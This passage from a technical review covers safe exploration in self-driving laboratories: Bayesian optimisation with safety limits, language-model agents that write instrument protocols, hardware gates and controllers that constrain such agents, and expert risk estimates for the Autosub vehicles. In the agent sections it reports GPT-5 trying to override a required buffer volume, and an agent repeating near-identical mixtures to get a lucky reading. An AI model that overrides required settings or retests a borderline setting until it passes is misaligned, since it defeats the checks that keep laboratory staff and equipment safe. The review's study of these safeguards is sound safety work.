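where $t$ is the number of the run and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about the curve. On the tenth run, with $\delta = 1\%$ and $\gamma_t$ equal to just 1, the margin would be more than 300 standard deviations. Later researchers proved much tighter bounds, but laboratories using the original formula would hardly ever have been able to leave their starting settings.

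Even a valid bound covers only the average result at a setting. If the average peak is 79 °C and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 °C, about 31% of runs will exceed 80 °C. To keep individual runs below 80 °C, the agent has to aim for a lower average.

The theorem also assumes that each run is separate and leaves the equipment unchanged. Sui and colleagues chose this simpler setting because it allows stronger guarantees than full planning, where each action can change the state of the system. In a real reactor, deposits could gradually weaken the cooling, so a feed rate that was safe in the first week might not be safe in the fourth.

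Their own tests used artificial curves and recorded data, including film ratings and muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the safety threshold, whereas an ordinary optimiser soon did. For one viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt first suggested *The Empire Strikes Back* and stayed above the threshold, while the ordinary optimiser's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it.

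### Trials on particle accelerators

Some of the most detailed physical tests come from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used software to adjust the magnets that shape the beam of a powerful proton accelerator. Particles that stray from the beam can damage the machine, so the software tried to reduce these losses while keeping 224 sensor signals below their limits. An interlock automatically shuts off the beam if a signal goes too high.

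The team's model treated any setting as unsafe until data suggested otherwise. Where a sensor had a warning level below its shutdown level, the software used the warning level as the limit and normally kept a further 10% margin below that. Some versions could move at most a tenth of the allowed range at a time.

At low beam intensity, with five magnets, the safe versions of the team's method caused no shutdowns. The same method without the safety rule caused one at step 19, and Nelder–Mead, a standard search method, caused one at step 12. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, exceeded a warning level but didn't trigger a shutdown. It reduced the losses about as far as the safe versions did, so the safety rule didn't worsen the final result in this test.

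The full-intensity test, with 16 magnets, was less successful. One safe version completed both of its runs, but another shut off the beam after 110 steps, and CMA-ES did so after 50. This test used an earlier configuration that had no safety margin and combined all 224 signals into one by taking whichever was closest to its limit. Kirschner and colleagues suspect either that the combined signal was less smooth than the model assumed or that noise pushed a sensor over its limit. They recommend a larger margin and a more cautious model.

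Small steps also saved time. A version with unlimited steps took about 1.5 times as long because the accelerator's control systems needed time to settle after each large change. The step-limited method also worked on the institute's X-ray laser, where the team observed no beam losses during tuning.

These trials show that safe exploration can work on a complicated machine and match the performance of human operators. One shutdown in three safe-exploration runs at full intensity is far too little data to estimate a failure rate, but it shows why the interlock had to stay in place. When a prediction was wrong, the interlock shut down the accelerator, so the error caused lost time instead of damage.

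### Reactors and chemistry

The evidence from chemistry is more limited. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe safe Bayesian optimisation as a more conservative option for materials laboratories, but the applications they list alongside it use methods that may break a limit while learning where it is. The reactor tests described below took place in simulation.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) simulates a search for the best temperature and acidity for a reaction over 50 runs. Its method lets a chosen fraction of runs break the safety limit and adjusts its safety margin as results come in. It stayed within that fraction at every noise level tested, while SafeOpt, an earlier method, did so only when measurement noise was large. Unlike SafeOpt's margin, the new method's guarantee doesn't depend on an assumed norm for the unknown function.

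*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also aims to keep violations below a chosen rate. When a new setting looks too risky, the agent uses the standard procedure instead. In tests on film ratings and a chemical reaction, few of the violations that the algorithm anticipated happened. Allowing results slightly worse than the standard procedure's let the agent explore more and find better settings. A limit on the violation rate works for failed syntheses, but a laboratory couldn't accept a 5% rate of runaway reactions.

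A third approach uses a fast controller to keep the experiment within the safety limit. In a simulated reactor, ordinary constrained optimisation often chose settings far beyond the limits, and the reactor stayed there until the next update. *ECCBO* (2024) uses a feedback controller that continuously adjusts the reactor to hold a restricted quantity, such as the concentration of an impurity, at a target. The optimiser chooses only the target, from values within the limit. In one test, the optimiser settled at the limit without ever choosing a target beyond it. This approach works well when an instrument can measure the restricted quantity continuously and the controller can react in time, as in the inner loop of the Glasgow chemistry robot.

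### When the curve is less smooth than the model assumes

In the feed-rate example, the agent allowed a rate of 3 mL per minute without first measuring the temperature at that rate. It relied on the assumed correlation of 0.8 with the slower rate. If the correct correlation were 0.4, the same reading of 69 °C would have given a bound of 82.7 °C, and the agent should not have allowed the faster rate.

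Kirschner and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a model whose length scale, the distance over which it predicts similar results, is too long. After a single measurement, the model wrongly classifies a range of settings as safe, and the algorithm tries an unsafe one. They advise plotting the predicted safe set after the first safe run and asking an expert whether it looks plausible. If a run comes close to the limit, the team should shorten the length scale or widen the margin. If later measurements show that the current setting is unsafe, the agent should return to an earlier safe one.

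Fiedler and colleagues measured how much damage a wrong assumption can do. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the theorem's margin with a convenient number, such as two, three or four standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial curve, using different margins:

| Margin | Campaigns with an unsafe run |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
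| Calculated from a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |

The calculated margins were meant to allow at most 100 unsafe campaigns. With the true norm, the algorithm easily met that target. But the calculation adds the norm to the number of standard deviations in the margin, and the curves in this study had a norm of 10. With a margin of ten standard deviations, the bound at 2 mL per minute in the example would be 110 °C, so the agent couldn't run even that rate.

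Nobody knows how to derive a reliable norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. A value that is too low permits dangerous runs, and one far too high stops exploration. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that users can't currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if that safety depends on such a value. Yet the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds as the most popular way to identify the safe set.

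One proposed fix is to estimate the norm from the data and deliberately err on the high side. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) does this and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. However, the first estimates have to come from the starting settings, where the curve may be unusually gentle.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to remove the norm from the safety rule. Their algorithm, LoSBO, determines which settings are safe using only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. Suppose the temperature rises by at most 8 °C for each extra mL per minute, and the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 °C. After a reading of 69 °C at 2 mL per minute, the highest possible peak at 3 mL per minute is 69 + 1 + 8 = 78 °C, so that rate is safe. If both assumptions are correct, this is certain, not just probable. The Gaussian process still chooses which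 safe setting to run, so its errors can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe.

In simulations, LoSBO was safe and often found better settings than a version of SafeOpt with a properly calculated margin. There is no proof that LoSBO will always explore far enough, but that is a reasonable trade-off when a violation could hurt someone.

Most safe methods also assume that very large measurement errors are extremely rare. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows in simulation that the usual bounds can be too optimistic when this assumption is false. Its method sets the bounds from sampled errors instead. In an experiment with a real robot arm, performance improved while the arm stayed within its safety limit.

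For chemistry, the maximum slope is easier to discuss than a norm, because an engineer can estimate how many degrees an extra mL per minute might add. It is still an assumption, and it is least reliable near a runaway, where a slightly faster feed can cause a sudden jump in temperature. If the true slope between 2 and 3 mL per minute were 15 °C instead of 8 °C, the peak could reach 85 °C in a run that LoSBO had certified as safe. The agent can't find the right maximum slope by experiment without making runs that must also be safe, so it has to come from calorimetry on small samples or from established chemistry.

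## Language-model agents and the checks between plan and instrument

Bayesian optimisation picks settings for a procedure that people have already written, whereas a language-model agent can also write the procedure. A chemist types in a goal, and the agent works out the amounts, the order of the steps and the commands for each instrument. King points out that this saves a laboratory from writing much of its own software but requires more reliability than generating text does. A wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

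### From a goal to a command

AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US, writes instructions for a robotic workstation called Big Kahuna. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a supervisor program that divides the job among five language-model agents. One clarifies the request, one calculates the chemical amounts with a separate tool, one arranges the vials, one sets the heating, stirring and timing, and one handles the final steps. The team split the work because a single agent tended to lose track of its instructions as the conversation grew.

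Before the finished protocol goes to the robot, the language model reviews it against a checklist that covers points such as consistent units, correct transfers between plates and sensible delays. It can repeat the review until it finds no more errors. Reviewing with the checklist made the procedures more correct. The model was better at catching wrong chemical amounts without the checklist, but it sometimes added needless steps, such as extra water.

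Language-model agents usually have neither an explicit belief nor a calculated failure probability. A self-check that finds no errors doesn't estimate how many remain. In the calorimetry example, the agent's knowledge of the mixture would be spread through the text of the conversation. The agent might well suggest testing the mixture first, and for good reasons, but it wouldn't calculate that the plan has a 0.5% risk of a runaway, so nobody could compare the plan with a 1% limit.

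### What people still did

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced results from experiments that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The goal was to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells. In each round, GPT-5 specified mixtures for 384-well plates, the laboratory made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next plates. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that six rounds over six months covered 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

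GPT-5 chose what went into the wells, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols. A validation program checked each design's plate layout and controls, and whether its reagents were available and its volumes permitted. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed validation. Staff also prepared and loaded the reagents. When GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the variation between identical wells, staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling among the system's limitations.

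The human contribution makes it hard to tell how much of the saving came from the model. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws that the validation missed. In one, GPT-5 tried to override a required buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the total volume over the specification. The team then added a rule against this error. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

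An error rate of 0.4% is low, but it counts only the flaws that the team noticed, and none of those wasted more than one plate. A thousandfold error in a dose would matter far more in a reaction that can run away. A second language model may not be a reliable safeguard. One scored the designs in the first three rounds, with instructions to act as a principal investigator, but Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that its scores identified better designs. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores.

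PNNL's researchers tested 20 versions of AutoLabs, ten times each, on five experiments that ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis on several plates. The final version's instructions loaded correctly every time for four of the experiments and occasionally had problems for the fifth. The robot fully carried out two of the five.

AutoLabs also relies on a person to review each protocol before it runs. Working with an expert systems engineer improved the results considerably, but the engineer still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When users without that expertise answered the system's clarifying questions, the protocols were less accurate than when AutoLabs proceeded without their input. Approval from someone who doesn't know the robot well may therefore add little protection.

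### Knowing the rules and acting on them

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests what language models know about laboratory safety. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios that test skills such as spotting hazards. None of the 19 models scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Zhou and colleagues warn that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust the models too much.

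A model that picks the right answer from a list may still write a dangerous plan. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities with pictures from a robot's cameras in a real laboratory. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 164 tasks. In a more open exercise, they also had to name the hazards in the scene, explain the danger and write a safe plan, or refuse the task if it was too dangerous.

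| | Multiple choice | Open safety tasks | Dangerous cases underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9% | 48.6% | 34.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

On average, the models scored 32 percentage points lower on the open tasks than on the multiple-choice questions. Some drop is natural because the two scores measure different things, but people marked the same way lost only about five points. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores but differed by almost ten points on the open tasks. One cause of the errors was too little attention to transparent objects, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory because much of the equipment is glass.

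Later models have also scored poorly. *LabOPBench* (2026) includes 21 questions on experiment safety and reports two scores for each model. GPT-5.5 got 42.9% and 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.3% and 40.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29.4% and 27.0%. With so few questions, a single answer changes a score by almost five points, so the ranking is unreliable. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

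All of these tests end with a written answer. *Labference* (2026) also tests physical action, scoring a robot's choice of action separately from its execution. In one task, the robot has to bring a balance to a target weight. If a weight misses the pan, the reading stays the same, and the robot has to work from that reading instead of its original plan. A GPT-driven system chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight of them. It sometimes dropped weights, and it was too slow for practical use. Some robot-control models moved weights skilfully but chose the wrong one.

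### Setting the allowed range

If a language model can't be relied on to notice every hazard, a laboratory can put checks between the model and the instruments. *Safe-SDL* combines several of these checks into one framework. It starts with a set of allowed conditions:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0,\; i = 1, \dots, m\}$$

Here $x$ describes the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots and the materials in stock. Each $c_i$ expresses one limit. For a limit of 80 °C, for example, $c(x) = T - 80$, which is positive when the temperature $T$ is too high. Other limits can keep incompatible chemicals apart, block a robot arm from certain areas or require one step to come before another.

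These checks are fast, and their results don't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasons are. The validation program in the GPT-5 campaign was one such check, although its main purpose was to confirm that the robots could carry out each design.

### Simulating before running

An operation can start and end within the allowed range but leave it partway through. *Safe-SDL* therefore proposes a fixed sequence for every physical operation. The agent submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment and records its current state. Software then simulates the whole operation and checks the result against the limits. The equipment runs the operation only if it passes, and sensors monitor the run for departures from the prediction. Finally, the system confirms that the outcome matches the request.

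*Safe-SDL* gives the example of an agent that proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle, so the system rejects the command and suggests a slower addition. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system accepts the new plan.

The simulator can catch this only if it models the relevant reaction. In the calorimetry example, a simulator that treated every new mixture as stable would approve the unstable 10% along with the rest. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that novel reactions may need conservative assumptions until experiments have characterised them. The laboratory can also find the simulator's errors by comparing its predictions with each result, but for a runaway reaction that comparison may come too late.

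### Asking a person

*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy, from a laboratory where people do everything and the AI only advises, to full independence, which it calls currently unachievable. At the levels in between, a person may approve every step, watch the AI work, or stand by while it operates within strict limits. Osprey, an existing system, requires a person to approve the whole plan before any hardware moves, and shows the reviewer how the steps depend on each other and what resources they need.

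Approval works best when the reviewer has few decisions to make and enough time to understand them. People who constantly watch routine data gradually stop paying attention, so a good interface highlights anomalies and hides the rest.

*Safe-SDL* also proposes giving a system more autonomy after it has run without an incident, typically for hundreds of operations. This is reasonable where accidents would do little harm, but such a record is weak evidence about the risk of serious ones. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident per operation has about a 74% chance of completing 300 operations without one.

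### Changing a command as little as possible

The last check works while the equipment is running. A controller reads the sensors, compares each command with the current state and adjusts it if the apparatus is approaching a limit. *Safe-SDL* bases this on control barrier functions, an established method in control theory. A function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside it. The model of the apparatus is

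$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $\dot{x}$ is how fast the state is changing, $f(x)$ is the change that would happen without a command, $u$ is the command and $g(x)$ is its effect. If the agent asks for $u_{AI}$, the controller sends the closest command that satisfies a safety condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{AI}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

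The left side of the condition is the rate at which $h$ is changing. The function $\alpha$ is zero at the edge of the safe region and grows with distance from that edge. The apparatus may therefore approach a limit quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and can't cross it.

In an invented example, a reactor must stay below 80 °C, so $h = 80 - T$. Cooling lowers the temperature by 2 °C per minute, and each mL per minute of reagent raises it by 4 °C per minute. If $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the condition limits the feed rate to $(2 + 0.5h)/4$. Suppose the agent asks for 3 mL per minute throughout:

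| Temperature | Highest feed rate allowed (mL per minute) | Rate the controller sends (mL per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 4.25 | 3 |
| 60 °C | 3 | 3 |
| 70 °C | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 76 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 80 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Up to 60 °C, the controller doesn't change the command. At 80 °C, it allows just enough reagent for heating and cooling to balance, so the temperature stops rising. The agent needs a record of the rates the controller used. Otherwise it will attribute the yield to a feed rate of 3 mL per minute, which the reactor didn't maintain.

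The guarantee depends on the model and on having enough control over the apparatus. Suppose the cooling fails and the mixture heats up by 3 °C per minute even with no feed. Above 74 °C, stopping the feed no longer satisfies the condition, and the controller can't take reagent back out. A laboratory therefore also needs protection that works without software. For high-pressure vessels, *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks, which open by themselves when the pressure gets too high.

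*Safe-SDL* is mainly a proposed framework. It uses the poor results on LabSafety Bench to argue that laboratories need such checks, and it points to systems that already use some of them. It also defines useful measures, such as incidents per hour of operation and the share of safe operations that the checks block. Laboratories would have to collect those figures before anyone could say how well the full set of checks works. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang and colleagues propose Safe-SDL as the gate for their own system, but they have not yet completed systematic hardware and safety tests.

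### A working gate in a physics laboratory

Firmer evidence comes from a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, which holds charged atoms in place with electric fields and controls them with lasers. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own control programs for the experiment, with a filter between the agent and the hardware.

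Every call to the hardware needs a digital token that is valid only for that exact call. To get one automatically, the agent submits its program to the filter, which runs it in a simulation and lists every operation the program would perform. The filter compares each frequency, signal strength and voltage with the limits the operators set for that device. If a value is outside its limits, the filter blocks the program. If the program uses a device with no listed limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, a person decides.

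People also authorise the most sensitive operations, especially those that could cause irreversible damage. The agent can't use some hardware. The filter always blocks commands to a device that releases oxygen, and the oven that supplies atoms to the trap isn't connected to the agent.

Within these limits, the agent built a full set of calibration routines from short prompts and some details of the equipment. It needed advice in only one of the five stages, where an operator told it to take more measurements and asked for a faster cooling sequence. The agent then cut the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19, with similar results. The filter also didn't block normal work, approving all 631 realistic calibration programs in a separate test.

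A harder task was to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines, which disturbs the ions. With the agent's correction, a delicate quantum state survived almost ten times as long, for about 1.5 milliseconds. This time the operators had to step in repeatedly, for example to choose a better measure of success. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent knew the physics but didn't recognise when its approach had stopped working and it needed to rethink the problem.

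By design, the filter checks only whether a program would push a device past its limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. Wang and colleagues designed it for an agent that makes mistakes. Because of their own tests with hostile programs, they don't claim that it would stop a determined attacker.

The automatic check also covers only programs whose operations are fixed before any measurement. If the next operation depended on a reading, the simulator would have to follow every possible result, and ten yes-or-no readings give 1,024 paths. The agent can still adapt by reading the results and writing a new program, but the filter can't automatically approve a program that contains a branching plan, the kind RAO\* produces.

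### What a check on each command misses

Two commands that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent adds a reagent at 5 °C, where it barely reacts, and then warms the flask to 40 °C. Both steps are within their limits, but unreacted reagent has built up in the flask and may now release all its heat at once. To catch this, a check has to track the amount of unreacted reagent or simulate both steps together.

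A gate that only allows or blocks also keeps no running total of the small risks it lets through, which add up over a campaign. The simulation step in *Safe-SDL* would be a good place to calculate that total, because the framework calls for an analysis of how uncertain conditions affect the outcome. A designer could use that step to estimate a whole procedure's probability of failure and deduct it from the campaign's risk allowance. The language model's plan would then have to satisfy a chance constraint, even though the model can't calculate one itself.

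Rules can't catch hazards that their authors didn't think of. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis in which an AI system made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer couldn't tell the two apart, so the system carried on and ended up with a complex mixture. The error mostly wasted work, but the system had run several steps with wrong information about what was in the flask. The laboratory fixed the problem by adding a second type of measurement.

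### Giving a language model an explicit belief

An agent that tracked probabilities might have been less sure of its product. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that tracking probabilities is difficult for a language model working in the usual way, by reading a growing log of actions and observations. The model may respond differently to logs that contain the same evidence in a different order or wording.

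In the tiger puzzle, for example, hearing the tiger on the left, then the right, then the left leaves an 85% probability that it is on the left, and so does hearing it on the left twice and then on the right. A planner that uses beliefs treats these histories identically, but a language model might listen again after one and open a door after the other.

One approach is to track the agent's beliefs outside the language model. A separate module applies Bayes' rule after each observation and gives the model only the resulting probabilities. In tests on the tiger puzzle and a simulated cybersecurity task, agents with the module earned higher rewards, had better-calibrated beliefs and made more consistent decisions. The people running the agent can also inspect its beliefs before each action, which is harder when the agent describes its uncertainty in words.

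The module needs a complete POMDP with all its probabilities filled in, which laboratories rarely have. A laboratory that did have one could use an ordinary planner, which would also calculate the execution risk. Keeping the language model is easiest to justify when it does something the planner can't, such as reading a supplier's safety sheet or proposing a new hypothesis.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that a language model with the module behaves as a proper policy over beliefs. This makes its choices consistent but not necessarily safe, because the model could still decide to scale up a mixture after reading that it has a 67% chance of being unstable.

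### A direct comparison with Bayesian optimisation

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model agent with Bayesian optimisation on the same robot. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target. Each method had one attempt at each of three targets, with 48 mixtures per attempt. The agent used Claude Opus 5 and could write and run its own analysis code. It wasn't told that the task involved dyes.

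| Target | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation | Mixtures needed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not matched in 48 | 11 |

The agent won on all three targets, and the model fees came to about $21 in total. It began with equal parts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone, and then fitted several kinds of curve to the results. It had access to Bayesian optimisation software but never used it.

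The comparison was somewhat unfair to Bayesian optimisation, which chose its first 12 mixtures at random. The agent matched two of the targets before Bayesian optimisation had begun to use its model. Better starting mixtures might have narrowed the gap, and some of it could be due to luck, since there was only one run per target. Qin and colleagues say that a more confident conclusion may require further experiments.

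The experiment used food colouring partly because it is safe, so it can't show how either method would behave near a dangerous limit. Once the agent decided that the remaining error was just measurement noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading. With dyes, this only wastes a few wells, but an agent that did the same with a temperature limit could keep testing a borderline setting until one reading came out low enough, and then treat the setting as safe.

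A laboratory could prevent this by keeping the choice of experiment separate from the safety rule, as LoSBO does. A language model could then replace the Gaussian process in choosing among the settings the rule allows.

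## Where failure probabilities come from and how they are tested

A plan with a calculated risk of 0.5% passes a 1% limit. If the true risk is four times as high, at 2%, the agent carries out a plan that the limit was supposed to forbid.

Planning also tends to select plans whose risk the agent has underestimated. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate plans, each with a true risk of 2%, and it estimates the risk at 1% for 50 of them and 4% for the rest. Under a 1% limit, it accepts only the first 50. Every plan it accepts is therefore twice as risky as it estimated, even though its 100 estimates average 2.5%, slightly above the true risk.

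### Sources of the number

Engineers can sometimes calculate a risk from physics, for example by comparing the heat a reaction releases with the heat the cooling can remove. The answer is wrong if an input is wrong or the equations leave something out. When planners sent a robotic vehicle beneath Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009, they assumed that the sea bed there was fairly flat. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports that the vehicle found a ridge some 300 metres high.

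A simulation runs such a model many times with random inputs, which shows how small errors combine. But it repeats the model's mistakes. If the simulated cooling pump can never break, a million runs will contain no pump failures, and more runs will make the estimated failure probability look more precise without correcting it.

Fault records come from real equipment, but often not from the equipment or conditions being assessed. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, looked for loss rates among autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs). As far as they knew, one manufacturer had lost none of its roughly 150 vehicles, while the Seaglider project had lost eight of its first ten and two of the next twelve. It isn't obvious which record applies to a new vehicle going somewhere no vehicle has been.

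Experts can estimate failure probabilities when data are scarce, but their estimates are often poor in these cases. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that invalid judgements are common when experts lack background data or feedback on how their earlier judgements turned out. Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that technical skill has no correlation with the ability to give unbiased estimates.

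Learned predictors, such as the neural network in ConstrainedZero, inherit the errors of the simulator used to train them and add their own. A Gaussian process's safety estimates depend on the assumed smoothness of the curve.

### A vehicle lost under the ice

Work on Britain's Autosub vehicles combined these sources. On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 disappeared under 250 metres of ice, about 15 km inside the edge of Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf. Nobody could recover it, so *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) could only give probabilities for the cause. A fault from manufacture or assembly was the most likely at 52%, followed by maintenance at 25%. The inquiry also found that the design team had no formal procedure for assessing risk, and called this a major management weakness.

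The vehicle's operator, the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, then developed a procedure for the successor vehicle, Autosub3. The owner states an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle, based on what it costs to buy, run and replace. The scientists list the missions they want, and the engineers calculate the probability of loss. If this probability is above the owner's limit, the team has to reduce the risk or drop some missions.

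The calculation started from Autosub3's fault records, which all came from open water. For *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) gave ten outside experts a list of 63 faults. The experts estimated the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

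The main analysis used eight of the experts, who disagreed widely. In one incident, the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction after its homing system failed. The experts' estimates of the probability of losing the vehicle if the same fault occurred under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. An average weighted by confidence gave 48%, while a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the weighted judgements instead of adding them, gave 24%.

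The choice of formula therefore halved the estimate. Brito and colleagues preferred the logarithmic pool in theory, but it lets a single expert who answers "zero" overrule everyone else. That happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water, so they used the average. They also found that one expert had based some answers on an earlier assessment by Griffiths, so those answers weren't independent.

### From faults to a survival curve

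The next step was to turn the judgements into a probability of surviving a given distance. Medical researchers use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator to work out how long patients survive. Brito and colleagues adapted it for faults that might or might not have destroyed the vehicle:

$$\hat{S}(r) = \prod_{r_i < r}\left(1 - \frac{P(e_i)}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat{S}(r)$ is the probability of surviving $r$ kilometres, $r_i$ is the distance at which fault $i$ occurred, $P(e_i)$ is the pooled judgement of the probability that the fault would cause a loss, and $n_i$ is the number of past cases still at risk at that distance. If a fault at 20 km has a 60% chance of causing a loss and 30 cases had reached that distance, the survival probability falls by 2%.

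The experts fell into two camps, so the team calculated separate curves for optimists and pessimists. For ice shelves, only two of the eight were optimists. The scientists had proposed four sets of missions, depending on the sea ice and how much they hoped to do:

| Missions | Loss the owner would accept | Calculated before changes | Calculated after changes | Monitored distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
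| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Full, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

The first figure in each range comes from the optimists and the second from the pessimists. Even the optimists' figures were far above the accepted levels.

The biggest change was to run the vehicle in water where the ship could retrieve it before each dive under the ice. On the optimists' curve, the probability of survival drops by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km and by only 2 over the next 70, so any fault will probably appear early, before the vehicle goes under the ice. Engineers also redesigned a steering motor that had failed, and the analysts removed that mission's faults from the data.

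The figures after the changes are somewhat suspect. The team chose the monitored distance so that the figures would exactly match the accepted levels, to avoid wasting ship time. The figures also come only from the optimists' model and include credit for successful runs that the vehicle had not yet made.

Griffiths's earlier single-expert analysis gave broadly similar totals, with a loss probability of 33–48% for the smallest set of missions. But the two models led to different plans for reducing the risk, because Griffiths's placed more of it in the first few kilometres. His model required only 25 km of monitoring, about half the distance that the panel's curve required for the largest set.

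### What happened at Pine Island Glacier

The expedition found no sea ice in January 2009, so the team began with the minimum set and planned to continue to the full set. Autosub3 completed a test run and three dives under the glacier. On the next dive, collision avoidance failed 55 km in and the vehicle hit the ice. It was damaged but returned to open water on its own.

That dive had also discovered the ridge, and the scientists wanted two more dives to study it. Three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision like this had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The team added this estimate to the model and calculated a 9% risk for the two new dives together. The centre's director approved the dives, and both succeeded. Autosub3 travelled 510 km under the glacier in all.

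The safe return is weak evidence of whether the risk estimates were right. A campaign with a 20% risk of loss succeeds 80% of the time, and one with a 53% risk succeeds 47% of the time, so a single success is only 1.7 times as likely at the lower risk.

In *On the reliability of expert’s assessments for autonomous underwater vehicle risk*, Brito (2018) later found a statistically significant difference between the optimistic model's predictions and the observed risk. Brito concludes that decisions about early missions in extreme environments must use the pessimistic model.

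### How much testing a limit needs

Testing could in principle replace all this judgement. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of 299 runs without a failure is slightly less than 5%. A team that completes 299 such runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$.

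Any failure raises the number of runs required:

| Failures seen | Runs needed to support a rate below 1% | Runs needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |

A system with a true failure rate of 4.7% would have at most one failure in 100 runs one time in 20, so a single failure in 100 runs does not establish a 1% rate. ConstrainedZero's five leaks in 100 simulated runs are compatible with a true leak rate of about 10%, twice its target.

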